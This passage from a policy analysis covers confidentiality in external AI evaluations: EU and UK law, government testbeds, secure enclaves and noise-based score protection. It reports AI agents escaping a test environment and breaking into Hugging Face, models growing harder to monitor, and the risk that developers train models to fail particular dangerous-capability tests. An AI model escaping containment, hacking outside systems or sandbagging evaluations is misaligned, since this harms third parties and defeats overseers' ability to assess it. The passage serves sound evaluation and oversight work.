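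Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn the maker of the file-transfer program about the flaw on page 14 without first deciding whose secret it is.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). It left Articles 78, 91 and 92 unchanged but gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that Heron's developer builds on Heron. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) lets the Office's inspectors enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. If it appoints outside experts to help monitor these products, it must share the resulting information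 with the relevant national authorities.

How the Office learns something therefore affects who else hears about it. If its experts help monitor the chatbot and find that the misuse filter fails, the relevant national authorities must be told. Articles 91 and 92 do not require this when a test of the model reveals the same failure.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it see the evidence, which may include documents from rivals or evaluators. Under the implementing rules, the developer's staff get redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the findings. Named outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer normally get the entire file without redactions. They must sign terms that forbid them to pass it on or use it for anything else, and the Commission may make them read it on its premises.

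This is a risk for third-party evaluators. If Heron's security company volunteers the map of its test network as evidence, the rules treat the company as having agreed to this kind of access. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm outweighs the document's importance to the developer's defence. The Commission's internal documents stay confidential, which probably protects tests that the AI Office writes itself. An evaluator that wants to keep its test questions secret would do better to run the test for the Commission and submit only the results.

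The Commission can ask the owner of a document to mark the secrets in it, justify each one and supply a redacted copy. If the owner doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. This is stricter than NIST's standard form because a company can lose protection by not responding, but more lenient because the Commission asks before that happens. When the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, it must give the owner a week to object, and then at least another week's notice before disclosing anything.

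### What the EU may publish

The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against products, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty, while taking confidential information into account. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules contain a matching duty for models, and the implementing rules do not require the Commission to publish test scores. They let the Commission ask companies to identify secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it expects to publish redacted versions.

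A member of the public can request the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's rough equivalent of FOIA. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The working attack on page 14 fits the public-security exception fairly well, whereas American officials have to look for a law written for another purpose to withhold it.

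### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

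The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking that a reply is optional. EU competition law distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline, from those it must answer, and the Digital Omnibus adopts the same distinction for AI products. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction. Under it, the developer "shall supply the information requested", so ignoring the letter would be unwise.

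The EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not tell Euractiv which companies received them.

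In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the EU was questioning about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU AI Office acted after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal powers make a practical difference here, because when CAISI or UK AISI gets an inadequate answer, it can ask again or stop testing, but neither produces the missing documents.

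Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties attach mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and an agent that breaks out of a test may be running on a model that is not yet on the market. If the developers are right that such a model falls outside the Act, the Commission has weak powers over the period when it could learn the most from tests. The Commission takes the opposite view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The implementing rules also let the Commission block a model temporarily before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

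In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from three research and campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, that urged the EU to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter complains that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. That criticism seems fair so far. The Commission's only known steps by late November were requests for information, so nobody outside it can say how well the rules on weights, logging and experts work.

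### The Code of Practice

The Act only briefly covers how a developer should assess its own model. The Commission published a more detailed voluntary code in July 2025, and the code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signing the code is easier, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

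A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have independent external evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it made reasonable efforts and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole, because the developer decides what to offer evaluators and a poor offer will attract few.

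The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include, depending on the test, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. In return, they must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also bars developers from storing or analysing what evaluators type and what the model replies, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This gives private evaluators protection similar to what the Commission gets from switching off the logs.

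Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and that evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. The Commission's implementing rules are much more specific but apply only to tests the Commission orders.

Under the code, developers give the AI Office two main documents: a framework that describes how the company manages risk in general, and a report on each model. The model report is normally due by the time of release and covers the risk assessment, the safeguards and, as far as confidentiality allows, the external evaluators' reports. The evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings.

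The Office gets the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For example, if US officials classified part of the Heron report, the American developer would have to leave that part out of the Office's copy, and the Office might not learn about the most dangerous thing the model can do. The Office could test Heron itself, but it would have to know what to look for.

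Developers publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's SB 53, the code doesn't require them to describe what kind of information they removed.

### British freedom of information

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and isn't a regulator. A developer can decline to take part if it dislikes the terms, so the law matters mostly after an evaluation, when somebody asks for the institute's records.

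Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the department has 20 working days to answer a request, as an American agency does. Appeals are easier, because a disappointed requester can complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then go to a tribunal. Some exemptions are absolute. Others require officials to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger. If UK AISI had written the Heron report, these would be the most useful:

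| Section | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? | Use in the Heron report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No | Any part that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, supplied |
| 24 | National security | Yes | The attack on pages 12–17 |
| 27 | Foreign relations, and other governments' confidences | Yes | Anything CAISI sent in confidence |
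| 31 | The prevention of crime | Yes | The attack, and the ways round the safeguards |
| 38 | People's health and safety | Yes | Little here, but vital for a chemical-weapons test |
| 41 | Information that someone supplied in confidence | No | The developer's account of its training and filter |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | The same account, and the contractor's test network |

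Sections 31 and 38 of the UK Freedom of Information Act cover information that US agencies have had less power to withhold since the Supreme Court's decision in Milner. British officials can withhold details of a working attack on the ground that criminals would use it, regardless of who found it or whether it has commercial value. Officials outside the police can also use section 31.

Section 23 covers Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main source of expertise on hacking, because the centre is part of GCHQ. If its staff helped to design a test, the parts of the record that come from them or relate to them are exempt from disclosure, and nobody has to consider whether releasing those parts would benefit the public.

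The exemption for confidences works much like FOIA's Exemption 4. It covers information the developer supplied, if the developer could sue for breach of confidence over its release, but not what UK AISI found out by itself. It may not cover the access agreement either. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that a contract between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair was not information the airline had supplied, because the two sides had negotiated it. To withhold an access agreement, officials would probably have to rely on section 43 and show that release would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests. The US Supreme Court dropped a similar requirement for Exemption 4 in the Argus Leader case.

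Heron's score is the hardest thing to withhold. The department could argue under section 43 that disclosure would harm the developer's sales, but it would then have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous product. If UK AISI already planned to publish the score, it could use another exemption to withhold it until publication.

### Official secrets law

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for government employees and contractors to disclose certain kinds of information without authority. The relevant kinds are information about defence or international relations, information received in confidence from other governments, and information whose release leads to a crime or would probably do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the courts have refused to recognise a general public-interest defence.

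The British law covers more people than the US Trade Secrets Act but fewer kinds of secrets. It applies to government contractors, so an employee of Heron's security company who leaked the attack on page 14 could face prosecution. But it does not cover a company's ordinary trade secrets, so a British official who revealed how the developer trained Heron would not usually be committing a crime under this Act. The official would probably lose their job, and the developer could sue for breach of confidence.

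The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The offence applies to anyone, including officials and an AI developer's own staff.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has no legal power to test models, but it regularly publishes results for named models from American developers. Its published findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered standard cyber tests, simulated attacks and the model's safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also publishes broader surveys, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

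The institute's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, illustrates what the institute discloses. Zero Energy is the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its designers hardened the network and did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run without human help, and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

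OpenAI agreed to give UK AISI versions of the models with the safeguards off, a kind of access that the AI Office has a legal power to obtain. UK AISI could also use the result to check a claim that OpenAI had made about its own product. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI concluded that its test supported that rating for both models.

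UK AISI published the test's weaknesses along with the score. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, and nobody was defending the network. The institute has acknowledged that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms, all of which an intruder would meet at a well-run company. An agency worried about embarrassment might have left out the setup mistake, which would have made the result look like stronger evidence than it is.

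Nobody had planted a vulnerability for the models to exploit, so they had to find their own, and their logs may well contain attacks that work on software in ordinary use. UK AISI therefore has good reason to withhold the logs from the public until the software's makers have fixed the flaws. It also has reason to withhold a detailed map of Zero Energy, because it has no harder range to replace it with.

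It is less clear how UK AISI would behave if a developer objected. In this case its findings agreed with OpenAI's assessment. If the institute contradicted a developer's rating, the developer could withhold its next model, and the institute could not order access. The AI Office could order access, at least once the model was on the EU market, but it has no duty to publish its findings.

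## Testbeds and methods for testing without full disclosure

Contracts, markings and secrecy laws allow people to be punished for misusing a secret, but only if somebody notices the misuse. The parties can reduce the risk of unnoticed misuse by arranging the test so that neither sees the other's secrets.

### Why both sides hold back

A developer won't hand over a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole product. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep its test secret.

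The evaluator has equally good reasons to keep its questions secret. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data. This can happen by accident if a company logs the questions and later trains on the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on a particular test of dangerous abilities, or to behave safely only on that test. If Heron's developer had a map of the contractor's network, it could train Heron to fail on that network and then sell it as harmless.

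The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. The problem gets harder as tests require deeper access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's design and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while working. Grey-box access lies in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts material such as training data and the developer's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Anything beyond black-box access is still rare.

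How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor is testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries, and access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting when a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. In detecting lies, auditors gained most from the first layer of activations they could read, and further layers added little.

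The lie-detection results come from four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The other two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so those results may not carry over to a model like Heron. An evaluator can still use the results when negotiating access. If the developer refuses to show a model's activations, the evaluator can ask for more queries instead, though this won't help much if the evaluator suspects the developer of cheating.

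Five arrangements for testing divide up the secrets differently:

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | Whom or what they must trust | Limits on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over an interface | Questions and answers | Answers | The developer's promises | Usually black-box only |
| Secure room at the developer | Most of what the testers do | Whatever the developer provides | The developer's staff and machines | Time, and an agreed scope |
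| Government testbed | The results | The results | The government, which holds both sides' secrets | The testbed's own tasks and capacity |
| Remote analysis | The evaluator's code | Results that the developer approves | The developer, to run the code on the real data | The evaluator can't browse |
| Protected hardware | Agreed results | Agreed results | The chip maker, the software and usually the cloud company | Difficult to set up, and slower for deep tests |

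### Access over an interface

Heron's testers used the simplest arrangement, a private connection. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the testers send it questions over the internet. This is quick and cheap, but the developer can read the questions. The developer can promise not to log them, but the testers have to trust that promise. They also have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the developer will sell.

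Giving evaluators access through an ordinary interface also creates risks for the developer. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use such an interface to work out features of a model's design, extract some of its training data, or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. These attacks take many queries, so a developer that limits queries for security also limits how much evaluators can test.

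### A secure room at the developer

Testers who work at the developer's office can in principle examine the weights without anything leaving the building. But the developer owns the machines and decides what the testers may take with them. It will probably also see the test questions, unless the two sides agree to keep its staff away from the logs.

Outside researchers can work at a developer's offices and still get limited access. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, though even an ordinary customer account lets a tester query the model being tested. OpenAI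 could also redact any non-public information from their report.

### Government testbeds

Another solution is to give both the model and the test questions to a neutral party. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, describes a trusted third party that hosts the test. Both sides rely on this host to keep the model private and the questions out of the model's training data. A government laboratory is an obvious candidate, since it doesn't sell models and its employees can go to prison for leaking trade secrets.

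NIST launched a testbed of this type, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, a model provider submits a model, and NIST runs the test in a closed environment and scores it. The data provider learns how well models do its task without building a test facility, and the model provider can compare its model with others on questions that none of the models has seen.

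NIST's AITE programme is open to anyone who accepts its participation agreement and rules, but it will accept only a "very limited number" of additions in its first phase. It started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST chooses early datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact they could have, and it tests models in the order they arrive.

NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as CUI. However, the programme's road map lists security sufficient for CUI data as a feature AITE will have "in its full realization". Both can be true if NIST can already protect what companies send but isn't ready for sensitive data from government operations. A company with a valuable dataset should ask NIST what protections are in place before sending it.

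The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connected the launch to the Hugging Face breach, but these tests wouldn't have shown whether a model could hack. AITE also suits released models better than secret ones, because NIST publishes each model's name and scores on a leaderboard, so Heron's developer would probably wait until after release to submit it.

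Three bills in Congress would create more testbeds, and they differ in whom they seem meant for:

- The TEST AI Act, which five senators introduced in May 2025, would have NIST and the Energy Department run a pilot programme. According to MeriTalk, its sponsors mainly want to check that the AI systems federal agencies use are secure and trustworthy. A working group would also help develop standards for testing.
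- The Future of AI Innovation Act, from February 2026, would create testbeds for the national laboratories and make CAISI permanent. It would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources, MeriTalk reported.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page House draft from 2026, would have NIST and the Energy Department set up security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies. These would also organise a public hackathon to test models, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

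The ban in the Future of AI Innovation Act could exclude some Chinese developers from a programme like AITE, whose published terms currently include no such rule. The ban wouldn't stop CAISI from testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

Moving tests to national laboratories would give NIST access to specialists in weapons and cybersecurity, but more people, including the laboratories' contractors, would see the secrets. A testbed that holds many companies' models and many evaluators' questions would also be an attractive target for spies, like GOLD EAGLE's store of unrepaired flaws.

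### Sending the code to the data

In remote analysis, the secret stays where it is and the evaluator sends a program to it. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops free software for this called PySyft. It works in five steps:

1. The owner publishes mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator writes a program and tries it out on the mock data.
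3. The owner reads the program and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
4. The owner's computers run the approved program on the real data.
5. The evaluator receives the result, sometimes after the owner has checked it.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried this with OpenMined on a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about dangerous germs. For safety they searched for three fairly mild ones, and UK AISI supplied documents about them for EleutherAI to mix in. The program was a keyword search:

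| Search term | Share of the relevant documents it found | Share of its hits that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis", a soil bacterium | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV", a respiratory virus | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

The search answered the basic question, since it found some relevant documents for all three germs. But it missed about two-fifths of the relevant documents on the two viruses, and nearly nine in ten of its hits for RSV were irrelevant. These errors came from the search method, not from PySyft, and better methods exist. But remote analysis makes such errors harder to correct. EleutherAI's staff could open the missed documents and see that many were about products and reagents, while the evaluator got only a summary. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before they send it.

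The evaluator also couldn't verify that EleutherAI had run the approved program or used the promised data. A dishonest developer could remove the worst documents and then run the approved program on the rest.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) announces a research agreement on testing AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors, and the findings will feed into voluntary standards. The announcement gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are AI's effects on productivity and the workforce. It doesn't name a developer or a model, so it doesn't show that CAISI will test unreleased models in this way, though the research will give CAISI's staff practice with the tools.

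### Hardware that proves which program ran

Protected hardware can solve the verification problem in the EleutherAI trial. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements that nobody else can forge.

When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the hash and sends it to both parties, who compare it with the hash of the program they agreed on. This check is called remote attestation. If the hashes match, the developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

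A matching hash proves only that the agreed program is running, so someone has to read the program first, which is a problem if it contains secrets. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that an enclave doesn't automatically keep code confidential, because the processor needs unencrypted code to start. But the enclave can start with a small public program that fetches the rest from encrypted storage. Trask and colleagues describe a way to approve code without reading all of it. A party may black out some lines if the software confirms that those lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

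In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined rehearsed the method using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of public biology questions as stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. Each side could block any computation, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes. The trial didn't hide the model's design, which would have been a problem with a commercial model.

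**The 2026 pilots.** In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a research institute that audits AI, used questions from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the replies. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

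Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that this approach eliminates the old compromise between risking exposure of the test questions and risking exposure of the model's weights. The technical report is more cautious. Google's engineers couldn't remove all its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's version of the operating system exactly, and Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation.

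Another weakness of the pilots was that Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, whereas the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud. An enclave protects its users if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, so AVERI was relying on the same company it was hiding its questions from. The method still makes it much less likely that the questions will end up in a training set by accident. To protect them from deliberate cheating, an evaluator would want a cloud and an attestation service that the model's owner doesn't run.

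**Looking inside the model.** Both of these trials tested what a model wrote. In June 2026 the think tank Pour Demain used an enclave to record the internal activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave's protection made this work take about 33% longer, while ordinary use of the same model took about 7% longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service, but it had little reason to exaggerate the 33% figure.

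Most of the delay came from the recording tool, which stops the chips from using a common shortcut. In timings that Tinfoil published, the tool slowed an unprotected run from 0.45 to 1.57 seconds, and the enclave raised this to 2.17 seconds. Improving the tool would therefore save more time than speeding up the enclave.

Enclaves have also had security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud, cites several known attacks. Its checks cover the enclave's base software so that users can reject a version with a known flaw. A developer that puts its weights in an enclave still risks someone finding a new attack while the weights are there.

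*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for a standard system, says the hardware is ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the layer that lets evaluators see a model's activations but not its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. The gap is wider for a test like Heron's, because all these trials used lists of questions, a search or a single model's activations. None ran an AI agent in a simulated company network for hours, which would require putting the whole network inside protected hardware as well.

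### How a score can reveal an answer

An enclave can keep every question secret and still leak information through its results. Suppose it holds 200 questions and releases only totals, and a model gets 142 right. Somebody then asks for the total without question 57, and the enclave returns 141 out of 199. The drop from 142 to 141 shows that the model answered question 57 correctly. With about 200 such requests, someone could learn the model's result on every question.

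This matters most on a test about weapons. Anyone who already has the model's answer to question 57 now knows that it is right, and a criminal might have no other safe way to check it. The same method works on private training data. An evaluator could count the documents that mention a germ, then count again without one particular file to learn whether that file mentions it.

Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent protects only some questions, depending on luck. Scores of 141 and 142 out of 199 are 70.9% and 71.4%, so both round to 71%. But if the model had started with 143 right, the two possible scores would be 71.4% and 71.9%, which round to 71% and 72%.

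Limiting requests works better. If the enclave releases one total and then shuts down, there is no second total to compare it with by subtraction. The score stays exact, but the evaluator can't get a breakdown by topic or correct the total after finding a mistake in a question.

A looser rule would allow several totals as long as any two sets of questions differ by at least 20. This blocks the request for 199 questions, but three permitted totals can still expose question 57:

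- Question 57 plus 20 others: 15 right
- Question 57 plus a different 20: 14 right
- Both groups of 20, without question 57: 27 right

The first two totals add up to 29 and count question 57 twice. Subtracting 27 leaves 2, so the model got question 57 right. The enclave therefore has to limit the number of totals as well as how similar they are.

**Adding noise** means changing each total by a random amount. Suppose the enclave draws that amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 questions. The difference between two totals then has a random error of about 4 questions, which hides the effect of a single answer. Somebody who guessed "right" for every question would be correct 71% of the time without seeing the totals, and would almost never have reason to change a guess after seeing the noisy ones.

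The noise makes the published score less accurate. About 95% of the time, the published score for this model would lie between 68% and 74%. This adds little uncertainty, because a test of 200 questions is already imprecise. As an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions, 71% has a margin of error of about 6.3 percentage points, which the noise increases to about 6.9. On a topic with only 20 questions, however, the same noise could move the score by 30 points in either direction, and it would also make Heron's six successes in ten attempts meaningless.

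Adding noise doesn't protect individual results if people can repeat a request and get new noise each time. Someone who got 100 totals for all 200 questions and another 100 for the 199 without question 57 could average out most of the noise and identify the result on question 57 about nine times in ten. The enclave should therefore return the same noisy total whenever it gets the same request, and stop answering after a fixed number of different requests. Differential privacy, the formal version of this method, tracks how much the answers so far could have revealed.

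### When a model leaves the test environment

The environment for a cyber test must contain the model as well as keep thieves out. One wrong network setting can connect a simulated company to the real internet, and a model told to break into computers may then break into ones outside the test. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems after escaping from a test environment.

The Hugging Face breach didn't trigger California's reporting duty, according to Goyal and colleagues. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly as involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Excluding evaluations makes sense while the model stays in its simulated network, where the test is meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, but much less sense once the model is inside a real company's network. Even when an incident is reportable, the reporting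 duty is to notify a state office and doesn't include telling the company that was hacked.

In August, weeks after agents had breached companies, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A voluntary framework can't by itself oblige a developer to report an incident. The European Commission can demand answers, as it has from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has to know about an incident first.

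Secret testing could make an escape harder to notice, because if the developer can't see the logs, only the evaluator can watch what the model does. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help. If a model altered its own software, the software would no longer match the approved hash and the enclave would stop. That seems optimistic for this kind of incident, since the chip takes the hash as the software loads, and a model can attack a real company through an open connection without altering any software.

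The contracts therefore need to specify who must report an escape and to whom. In the Heron test, the contractor would probably notice an escape first, but it has a contract only with the agency. The agency would have to tell the developer, and nobody would clearly have to tell the victim. Each contract could require whoever notices an escape to stop the test, save the logs, and warn the victim and the other parties the same day. The victim needs to know which of its systems the model reached, when, and what it changed. None of this requires the developer to explain how Heron works or the contractor to reveal its test.

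## What third-party evaluators may see and publish

What an outside evaluator may publish depends mainly on how it got access to the model. Some evaluators have an agreement with the developer, who usually reads their draft before it is published. Others, like the security company in the Heron case, work for a government agency. A third group tests models without asking permission, either by buying the product as any customer can or by downloading the model if its weights are public.

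| | Agreement with the developer | Work for an agency | No permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can see | Whatever the developer agrees to show, sometimes including unreleased models and internal data | Whatever the agency may lawfully pass on | The public product or public weights |
| Who can hold up publication | The developer, if the contract says so | The agency, and often the developer through its own agreement with the agency | Nobody in advance, though the company can close the tester's account |
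| What it may tell a government | What the contract allows | Everything, to the agency that hired it | Anything it found |
| What a government may tell it | Uncontrolled information, or more under an agreement | Controlled information it needs for the job, and classified information if its staff have clearances | What any member of the public can get |

An evaluator working without permission has the most freedom to share its findings but the least access to the model. If it had bought Heron after release and found the flaw in the file-transfer program, it could have warned the program's maker, CAISI and the newspapers the same afternoon. But it couldn't have tested Heron with the safeguards off.

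An evaluator that learns something alarming from a developer's confidential material can't report it to CAISI on its own if its contract with the developer forbids this, because CISA 2015 doesn't override the contract. It has to persuade the developer to report the matter, or negotiate a clause beforehand that lets it report to a named agency. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an agency that wants to share a second developer's secrets with the evaluator normally needs that developer's consent.

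The same organisation may work with companies and governments at once. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR, it also belongs to NIST's consortium, works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. None of these relationships by itself allows METR to share one party's confidential information with another, so it needs a way to keep each party's information separate internally.

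### Vetting and secrecy inside an evaluator

A developer that signs a nondisclosure agreement with an evaluator relies on a few dozen people to keep its information confidential. METR (2026) outlines how it tries to ensure this. It checks new hires' backgrounds and references, then trains them individually, with a colleague playing a curious outsider who asks awkward questions.

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and starts the name of every document and chat channel with its level. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, staff assign the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even in conversations where both people know which model it is, and call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its replies, and they work in a separate secret copy of METR's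 software.

METR warns its staff about some leaks that are easy to miss. The screen outside a meeting room may show the meeting's name. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even a truthful "no, we don't have that model" is a leak, because if staff answer "no" about four companies and then refuse to answer about a fifth, the questioner can infer that METR has the fifth company's model.

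METR's staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information, and must avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official communications. This protects secrets, but a researcher who knows from confidential information that a company's public claim is misleading can't say so in an interview. The correction has to wait for a formal report, which the company may have the right to redact.

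Developers also have to worry that attackers will steal what they share with evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR deserves credit for publishing this, since the news can't have helped it negotiate access.

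### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic is an unusually well-documented example of what an evaluator can get from a developer and what it has to give up. METR examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Outsiders can hardly test this, because the evidence is information such as how fast unreleased models are improving and how staff spend their time.

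METR staff worked on their assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, headcount and use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models and included surveys of employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

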